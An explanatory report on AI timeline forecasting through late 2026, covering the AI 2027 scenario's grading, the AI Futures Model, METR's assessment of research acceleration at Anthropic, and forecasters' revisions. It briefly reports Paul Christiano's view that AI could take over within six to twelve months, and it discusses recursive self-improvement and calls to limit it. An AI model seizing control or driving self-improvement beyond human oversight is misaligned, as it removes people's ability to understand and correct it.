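The largest disagreement was about feedback. Schwarz argued that if a piece of software takes a person six months to write, researchers may need about as long to produce training examples of such work or to check an AI's attempts. Lifland expected the skills that AI learns on tasks with clear feedback to carry over to vaguer tasks. But he acknowledged that AI had repeatedly exceeded his expectations on easily checked benchmarks while affecting real work less than he would have predicted from the scores.

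FutureSearch also expected the cost of running AI to fall about tenfold a year, not 50-fold. Its main concern among unforeseen difficulties was communication, since a team of AI agents would have to divide up a project and then combine the parts.

FutureSearch's forecasters also doubted whether companies would use their best AI for research when they could sell it to consumers. *AI 2027, 6 Months Later* (FutureSearch, October 2025) judged that only Anthropic was concentrating heavily on using coding agents to speed up its own work, and that OpenAI had moved towards consumer products. This objection weakened in the first half of 2026 because OpenAI greatly increased the share of its research compute devoted to AI coding.

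### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced its separate timelines and takeoff models with one simulation, which it described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). The first milestone is now the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI. This is a somewhat easier standard than the superhuman coder. The simulation has three stages:

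1. It projects a company's effective compute and uses METR's trend to estimate how much the company needs for an Automated Coder. AI speeds up the research along the way.
2. It estimates how quickly AI improves at "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them. When AI matches the best human researchers at this, it becomes a Superhuman AI Researcher.
3. AI then does all the research, and the simulation calculates how long it takes to reach superintelligence.

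Lifland's central values gave a forecast of December 2031 for the arrival of a superhuman coder. The older time horizon method had given January 2027 with the accelerating curve and September 2028 with steady doublings, so the new date was about five years later than the first and about three years later than the second.

| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Less help from AI in research before coding is fully automated | 2 years |
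| New estimates, mainly of how the time horizon grows | 1 year |
| Slower growth in companies' compute and staff | 1 year |
| Counting compute for experiments as an input to research | 1 year |

The largest delay came partly from the programming error and partly from an assumption the forecasters had not realised they were making. In their old model, software would improve twice as fast forever if AI doubled the pace of research, as though ideas never got harder to find. Slow progress on METR's tasks during 2025 accounted for only about seven months of the five-year delay, so the new dates mostly reflected corrections to the forecasters' reasoning rather than a stall in AI progress.

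A rapid takeoff was also less likely under the new model. In the scenario's model, each doubling of AI's speed-up of research took about 30% less time than the last. In the new model's central case, if only research taste improved, each doubling would take 20% longer than the last, and an intelligence explosion would need more compute to continue. The doublings still got faster in 38% of the simulations.

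Kokotajlo's overall median for the Automated Coder was now 2030, and Lifland's was mid-2032. Kokotajlo said he leaned intuitively towards an earlier date but was mostly following the model. He thought benchmark trends would probably slow within a year or two, and wrote that he would move his forecast earlier if they didn't.

Several newspapers reported that AI 2027's authors had postponed their prediction. The AI Futures Project complained that these articles compared the old most likely year with a new median, and presented results based on Lifland's settings as Kokotajlo's view. By January 2026, Kokotajlo's own median for Top-Expert-Dominating AI had moved from 2028 to December 2030, a smaller delay than some headlines implied.

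### Grading the scenario

By early 2026, the scenario's first chapters could be checked against events. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, expressed progress on each numerical prediction as a pace, where 100% means that events moved as fast as in the scenario and 50% means half as fast. For example, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when the scenario appeared in April 2025. In the scenario, valuations reached $500 billion in June. OpenAI reached that figure in October, after six months instead of two, a pace of about a third.

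OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. But the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, was only 74.5% in mid-2025, below the scenario's prediction of 85%. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the April 2025 model, but at only 66% of the pace on the authors' published graph, which contained an error.

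The average pace across categories was between 58% and 66%, depending on the method, which Lifland and Kokotajlo summarised as roughly 65%. The individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but the two forecasters trusted these figures less. In July 2026 they added that, based on newer data, the pace was closer to 75%. They also judged most of the descriptive predictions to be on schedule, including the prediction that companies would advertise AI assistants widely but few people would use them.

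Lifland and Kokotajlo converted the pace into dates by stretching the scenario's timeline. In AI 2027, the takeoff lasts from the beginning to the end of 2027, or from about 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, it would last from 32 to 51 months after publication, or from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, it would last from about August 2027 to the end of 2028. They also expected compute and staff to grow more slowly, and when they allowed for this in February, their dates became mid-2028 to mid-2030.

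The grade is reasonable evidence that AI 2027 correctly predicted the direction of AI progress in 2025 but expected it somewhat too soon. It is much weaker evidence about the takeoff, because almost nothing in the first chapters depends on AI speeding up its own development, whereas the later explosion depends on speed-ups of 5, 25 and 250 times. If the real speed-ups are much smaller, the takeoff might fizzle out instead of happening at three-quarters of the predicted speed, while larger ones could make it quicker than in the scenario, even after a slow start.

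One of the graded measures, how much AI was helping software research, bears directly on this feedback, and it was behind the scenario's pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo had lowered their estimate for early 2025, so their estimate for the end of that year was about the same as their original estimate for its start.

### The revisions of April and August 2026

The slowdown that Kokotajlo thought likely had not come by the spring. His median for the Automated Coder, which had already slipped forward to late 2029, moved to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave these main reasons:

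- METR had published a new version of its time horizon measurements, which showed a faster trend.
- New models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had continued the rapid growth seen since 2024.
- Kokotajlo reduced his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four, and Lifland reduced his to 4.5.
- Kokotajlo lowered the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

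The last change was a judgement about how to interpret the measurements. Dividing the requirement by three removes about 1.6 doublings, or about six months at four months per doubling, which is a large part of a revision of around a year and a half.

The forecasters also had evidence from outside METR's tests. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was earning over $2.5 billion a year by early February, nine months after its release. Some researchers at AI companies still predicted that AI research would be automated even sooner, though the forecasters gave this little weight.

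By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wanted to depend less on time horizons. Nobody knew what horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and people disagreed strongly about how much doublings would speed up. Their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) added two other methods. One extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue to the level they expect when an Automated Coder arrives. The other, which they preferred, extrapolates coding uplift, meaning how many times as fast a company's engineers work with AI as without it.

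In the simplest version, the part of the uplift above 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 in August 2026, that the excess doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The excess then has to grow from 1 to 19:

log₂ 19 × 5 months ≈ 21 months

This gives May 2028. The result is sensitive to the present uplift, which is hard to measure. A METR study had found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, but METR thought this was too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. In April, answers from Anthropic's staff had averaged 4. With the other two estimates unchanged, an uplift of 1.04 would delay the date to spring 2030, and an uplift of 4 would bring it forward to September 2027.

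The five-month doubling time was also partly a judgement. Anthropic's surveys implied that uplift had risen from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the excess over 1 had doubled about every two months. Kokotajlo and his colleagues lengthened this to 3.5 months because one model, Mythos Preview, was unusually far above Anthropic's earlier trend. Kokotajlo then chose five months, partly out of respect for other researchers who thought growth was slower. People may overestimate how much AI helps them, but a constant exaggeration would not explain such rapid growth.

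The three methods gave similar dates, which the forecasters found somewhat encouraging. But the same people chose the inputs for all three, so the agreement is less reassuring than agreement between independent forecasts. The forecasters also considered factors outside the model when setting their final dates for the Automated Coder.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
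|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

All of these dates assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, without a government slowdown. The group also added a delay to its takeoff model, because a company has to train a new AI system before it can benefit from a better algorithm. This change made very fast takeoffs less likely in the model, for the same reason that Ord's generation time limits how quickly a system can improve itself.

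Kokotajlo's median was now only eight months later than the scenario's date for a superhuman coder, though for a slightly easier milestone. Lifland's was almost three years later than the scenario's date, and he still saw a 10% chance that the Automated Coder would not arrive until after October 2070.

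## Measured acceleration and new forecasts, autumn 2026

In August 2026 forecasters still relied on staff surveys, benchmark trends and their own judgement to estimate how much AI was helping AI research. METR published better evidence on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), after its staff had spent eleven weeks inside the company. Within days, several forecasters had changed their predicted dates.

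### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which the team used mostly to analyse data. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that the team did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

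The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast this score has risen since October 2025 with how fast it rose from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Quantity | METR's estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of the index since October 2025, relative to the earlier rate | 1.9 times, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8 | Calculated from benchmark scores |
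| The same, with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times | Calculated from benchmark scores |
| The same, with other developers' models included | 1.4 times | Calculated from benchmark scores |
| Anthropic's overall pace of improvement on well-specified tasks | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising | Judgement, partly from unpublished evidence |
| AI's share of the current acceleration | Perhaps 80% | Guess |

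A factor of 1.9 means that in one year Anthropic made almost two years of progress at its old rate. METR gave two possible reasons for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its acceleration look larger than it was, or the company may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argues that the scores of unreleased models rule out the interpretation that the trend was unchanged apart from a single jump at Anthropic's Mythos. Released models alone could support that interpretation. Including the unreleased models also raises the estimate from about 1.7, which Anthropic had published with an earlier model, to 1.9.

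The 80% figure applies only to the acceleration in autumn 2026. METR thought other factors had probably contributed when progress first sped up in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also listed ways it could be wrong. The earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the change, and Anthropic's models now answer so many benchmark questions correctly that the scores are less informative. On the other hand, AI might be closer to automating the research than the published data suggest.

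### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The removed material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose where they depended on redacted evidence, but it acknowledged that readers have to rely on its judgement more than they should.

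Publishing everything might not have settled the matter, because much of the withheld evidence had several plausible interpretations. The most important omission for forecasting is the analysis of bottlenecks. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year. This finding bears most directly on whether the self-improvement loop will strengthen, but nobody outside the two organisations can check it. Mowshowitz backed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company.

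The process also had some problems. Halfway through, Anthropic withdrew from a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also noted that it could lose future access to companies by criticising redactions.

In August, Anthropic published a document stating that AI's boost to its research was substantial but less than twofold. The private version was less definite, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two, which it considered more likely to be too high than too low, but it also called a true figure above two plausible. From numbers in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of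 1.97. In a separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, set out its two conditions in a post the day after the assessment appeared, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026):

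1. Anthropic observes or expects overall progress in capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research.
2. The increase is plausibly due to AI automating research, as opposed to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

In the first version of its IPO filing, Anthropic warned that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who had not worked on the assessment or seen the redacted parts, thought the company had already met it. On 10 November Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

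The policy allows an announcement to be based on either observed or expected acceleration, so this one is partly a forecast. It shows that Anthropic's managers expect a large acceleration, but it should not count as a second measurement of acceleration.

### METR's tests of public models

On 20 November METR published new tests of publicly available models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's tasks, mostly in software, were doubling about every 3.6 months. On a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers, the best public models could complete tasks of up to 27 hours half the time.

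METR needed harder tasks because the old ones had stopped distinguishing between strong models. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), published in March, Cotra cited an estimated horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% range from 5.3 to 66. In January she had forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance of exceeding about 15. After Opus 4.6 she thought that forecast was much too low. The November result of 27 hours is close to it, although the change of tasks makes the comparison rough.

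If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach a working month (about 167 hours) in September 2027 and a working year (2,000 hours) in October 2028. In April, Kokotajlo thought an Automated Coder would need a horizon of about a year. If so, the steady trend in public models implies an Automated Coder in late 2028. Forecasts of a more capable system in 2027 therefore depend on faster doublings, unreleased models that are far ahead of public ones, or a shorter required horizon.

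Models did worse on tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two such tasks. Models designed new tests of AI, but METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful. Models also graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Companies train models on coding and mathematics by rewarding correct answers. This is much harder to do for choosing a research direction, because success is vague or takes months to confirm. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often criticised inflated claims about AI, was not surprised by the weak results. He welcomed the more open-ended tests and wanted many more.

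### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

The same month, OpenAI published a different kind of evidence in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), which reported the pretraining losses of its base models on the company's own code. The models had not seen this code in training. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training a language model, in which it learns to predict text, and the loss measures how bad the predictions are.

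METR examined these figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) and calculated that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the resources used in training, would suggest a slowdown instead.

This supports METR's conclusion about Anthropic, because it comes from another company and doesn't depend on benchmark questions or on what staff believe about their own productivity. But a loss that falls seven times faster doesn't mean that ability rises seven times faster, because nobody knows a fixed rate for converting one into the other. The losses also don't show how much of the improvement came from AI's help with the research. OpenAI forecast that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027.

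### How much faster the researchers must be working

A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger speed-up of the people doing the research. Cotra worked this out in three steps.

The first step separates algorithms from training compute. If each used to contribute half of the growth in effective compute, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for the overall growth rate to double. If algorithms used to contribute two-thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Because METR was unsure about the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it, Cotra used a range of 2 to 3.

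The second step separates labour from experiments. Cotra assumed that they matter equally, so algorithmic progress is proportional to the square root of labour times the square root of compute for experiments. Labour then has to rise by a factor of 4 to 9, the square of 2 to 3.

The third step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, while the human workforce grows no faster than before. AI's contribution must therefore keep rising just to hold progress at double its old pace. Cotra estimated that after several months at that pace, AI would need to speed up labour about tenfold. Anthropic's staff had informally reported a speed-up of about twelvefold from using internal models.

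Cotra compared this to researchers who live through ten days for every day that passes outside. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve far less, because they would duplicate and delay one another's work. She considered her figure very uncertain, and people's estimates of their own speed-up are often unreliable, so the two numbers may agree partly by chance.

In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, the economist Karthik Tadepalli (2026) disputed the assumption about experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to increase their compute in the same proportion. He calculated that if Anthropic did so, AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration.

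He illustrated the relationship with an equation from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

AI would have to multiply labour by 7.4 to make software progress three times as fast through labour alone. If compute rises in the same proportion as labour, tripling both is enough. Tripling labour alone would make progress only 1.8 times as fast.

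METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but companies also use a great deal of compute for experiments, so that finding does not refute Tadepalli's objection. If AI made the extra chips worth buying, it is still indirectly responsible for the progress they brought. But a software-only intelligence explosion depends on how much AI can achieve when the supply of chips barely grows, and his argument lowers the estimate of that.

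A large rise in the amount of code is even weaker evidence of faster research. Thomas Kwa of METR considered programmers who spend half their time coding and half on other work that AI cannot speed up. If that other work strictly limits what they can achieve, instant coding would at most double their useful output. A larger rise in code would mean either that AI also helps with the other work or that people are producing less valuable code. Kwa noted that some of his colleagues disagreed with his assumptions and conclusion.

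### From a speed-up to a date

On 10 November the AI Futures Project revised its forecasts using METR's estimates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7, which is 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 is about 1.7). In August, even the most aggressive version of their model, which used Kokotajlo's settings, had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November.

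The surprise is smaller if either of METR's two estimates is too high. The next table makes the same calculation with other values.

| Overall pace compared with the past | Speed-up due to AI if its share is 80% | Speed-up due to AI if its share is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 1.4 times | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 2 times | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 3 times | 2.4 | 1.7 |

With METR's estimate for all developers and a share of 50%, the result is 1.2, which is within the range of 1.15 to 1.3 that Greenblatt had expected for 2026.

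The AI 2027 scenario did not reach a speed-up of 1.7 until April 2027, five months after November 2026, so Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI-driven acceleration was ahead of the scenario. On most other measures, events had moved more slowly than in the scenario. The two findings are compatible because AI research can speed up before AI has much effect on revenue or the wider economy.

They then estimated when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive. This is roughly when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

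| Method | Main assumption | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | AI's skill at choosing experiments and learning from them keeps rising at its recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | The speed-up that staff report keeps growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Levels of automation | The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation keeps changing as it has so far | Late 2027 |
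| Uplift per benchmark point | Each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index helps research by a larger factor than the last, and this factor keeps rising | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model | A software-only intelligence explosion occurs, with superintelligence in about a year | Some time in 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | The group's existing simulation is sound, once restricted to runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

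The research taste method gives two dates because one calculation allows for uncertainty in its inputs and the other does not. The method based on uplift per benchmark point gives December 2027 if staff reports of earlier speed-ups are accurate, and July 2027 if AI gave no meaningful help a year ago, since the rise in uplift would then have been steeper.

Most of the simple methods are cautious in one respect, because they leave out the extra speed that further automation would bring. But they are less independent than they look, since several draw on data from a single company. The method based most directly on staff reports gives the latest date. Benjamin Todd also extrapolated Anthropic's figures on automation and got a similar result, with Claude leading the company's internal research by mid-2027 and the work plausibly close to full automation by the end of that year.

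For the filtered model, the forecasters ran their existing simulation many times with varied inputs and kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026. The median arrival date in those runs was February 2027. When they also required a factor of 1.2 in May 2026, the median moved later, because the remaining runs had been accelerating less steeply.

There are two reasons to distrust the February date. First, the model gave less than 4% probability to something that then seemed to happen, so the model may be wrong, and the few runs that matched may have matched for the wrong reasons. Second, in the typical run that survived the filter, AI's research taste already equalled that of a median researcher in September 2026. METR later found that models could not design a single useful test, which suggests that public models, at least, were not at that level.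 Lifland and colleagues looked for the reasons their model had failed, but described this analysis as highly preliminary and reached no firm conclusion.

All the forecasters in the update nevertheless predicted that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI would arrive before 2028. In August, Lifland's median date for the less demanding Automated Coder had been January 2030. Less than three months later, he expected a harder milestone more than two years before that date. The group named METR's report as the largest single influence.

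These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. The same authors called for such a slowdown, with an industry-wide pause first and then an international agreement, because they thought companies were not on course to make a Superhuman AI Researcher safe. If they persuade people, 2027 may pass without such a system, and that would not show that the forecast was technically wrong.

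### Other revisions and doubts

Many other people shortened their forecasts in November. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reports that the forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave three days of talks and an interview to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano expected very rapid progress very soon and thought AI could take over within six to twelve months. He wanted developers to pause until alignment and security methods were much better. Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030.

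Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had given a similar date before METR's report. In October he put AGI two to three years away, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026).

These forecasts concern different events. Christiano described a possible loss of human control, which could come before or after AI reaches a given level of ability, while Patel forecast when superintelligence would arrive and Hassabis when AGI would. All of them expected dramatic change much sooner than 2050, the expert panel's conditional median in the spring. But people who have changed their minds are more likely to publish than people who have not, and many of the November revisions responded to the same report, so the revisions are closer to one piece of evidence than to several.

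Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the revisions but put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat less than 50%. If nobody slows development, he would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028. His main reason was that measurements of past progress are noisy, and with exponential growth a small error in the estimated rate of acceleration can change the forecast date greatly. He also worried that some people were starting to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome instead of a serious possibility.

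He thought much of the revision was overdue. Six weeks before METR's report, the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 had already given a speed-up of at least 1.5. Anthropic and OpenAI had also been saying publicly that their research was accelerating. Forecasters who believed them would have had less reason to change their forecasts in November. In his view, part of the sudden shift came from forecasters' earlier distrust of the companies, which METR's access allowed them to drop.

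The sceptics mostly questioned how much can be concluded from the numbers. Tadepalli accepted that research had accelerated but attributed more of the acceleration to chips, and Kapoor doubted how far success on checkable tasks carries over to open-ended work. Neither objection implies that progress will be slow. If Tadepalli is right, Anthropic could keep accelerating for as long as it can buy enough compute. AI could still transform mathematics and software if Kapoor is right, with people continuing to choose the research directions.

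### Why the loop still needs people

METR measured faster progress at a company that gives its human researchers AI. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own. Anthropic researchers described "signs of life" suggesting this could change soon.

A good deal of human work may remain even after a tenfold speed-up of labour. In Davidson's 2023 model, a tenfold rise in research output means that AI can do between 54% and 90% of the tasks. If only people can do the remaining tasks, research would stop without them, however fast the rest had become.

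The pace of progress can also double without continuing to accelerate. If AI kept helping with research only as much as it did in October 2026, ideas would keep getting harder to find, and in the economists' model the pace would gradually fall back towards the old rate. The observed doubling is therefore compatible with a self-improvement loop that fades out, although Cotra's third step implies that AI's help must have been growing for the faster pace to last. She wrote that if that growth compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

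Cunningham and colleagues' condition for a self-sustaining loop is that every 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index double the amount of research done. This can be tested roughly by comparing the fourfold speed-up they used with the twelvefold one that staff reported in the autumn. The increase is about 1.6 doublings, so it would meet the condition if the models responsible scored less than about seven points above the earlier ones. Anthropic has the scores to make this comparison, but the result would still depend on informal reports of productivity.

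Company leaders also describe a loop without people as still to come. Sam Altman had announced by August that the singularity had arrived, but in a podcast interview on 6 December he described humanity as "on the eve of the singularity". *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) reported the next day that he gave no date and said he could not make a confident prediction even about 2029.

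Altman was not very confident that people could "push the button on full RSI" (recursive self-improvement) without something going wrong for them. He expected that governments would need to limit how fast and how far the process could go, and how much smarter than people AI could become, so that people could still understand it and predict what would happen. He found this hard to accept because he naturally favored faster technology. He did not think the limit had to be permanent, because he expected people to become smarter too.
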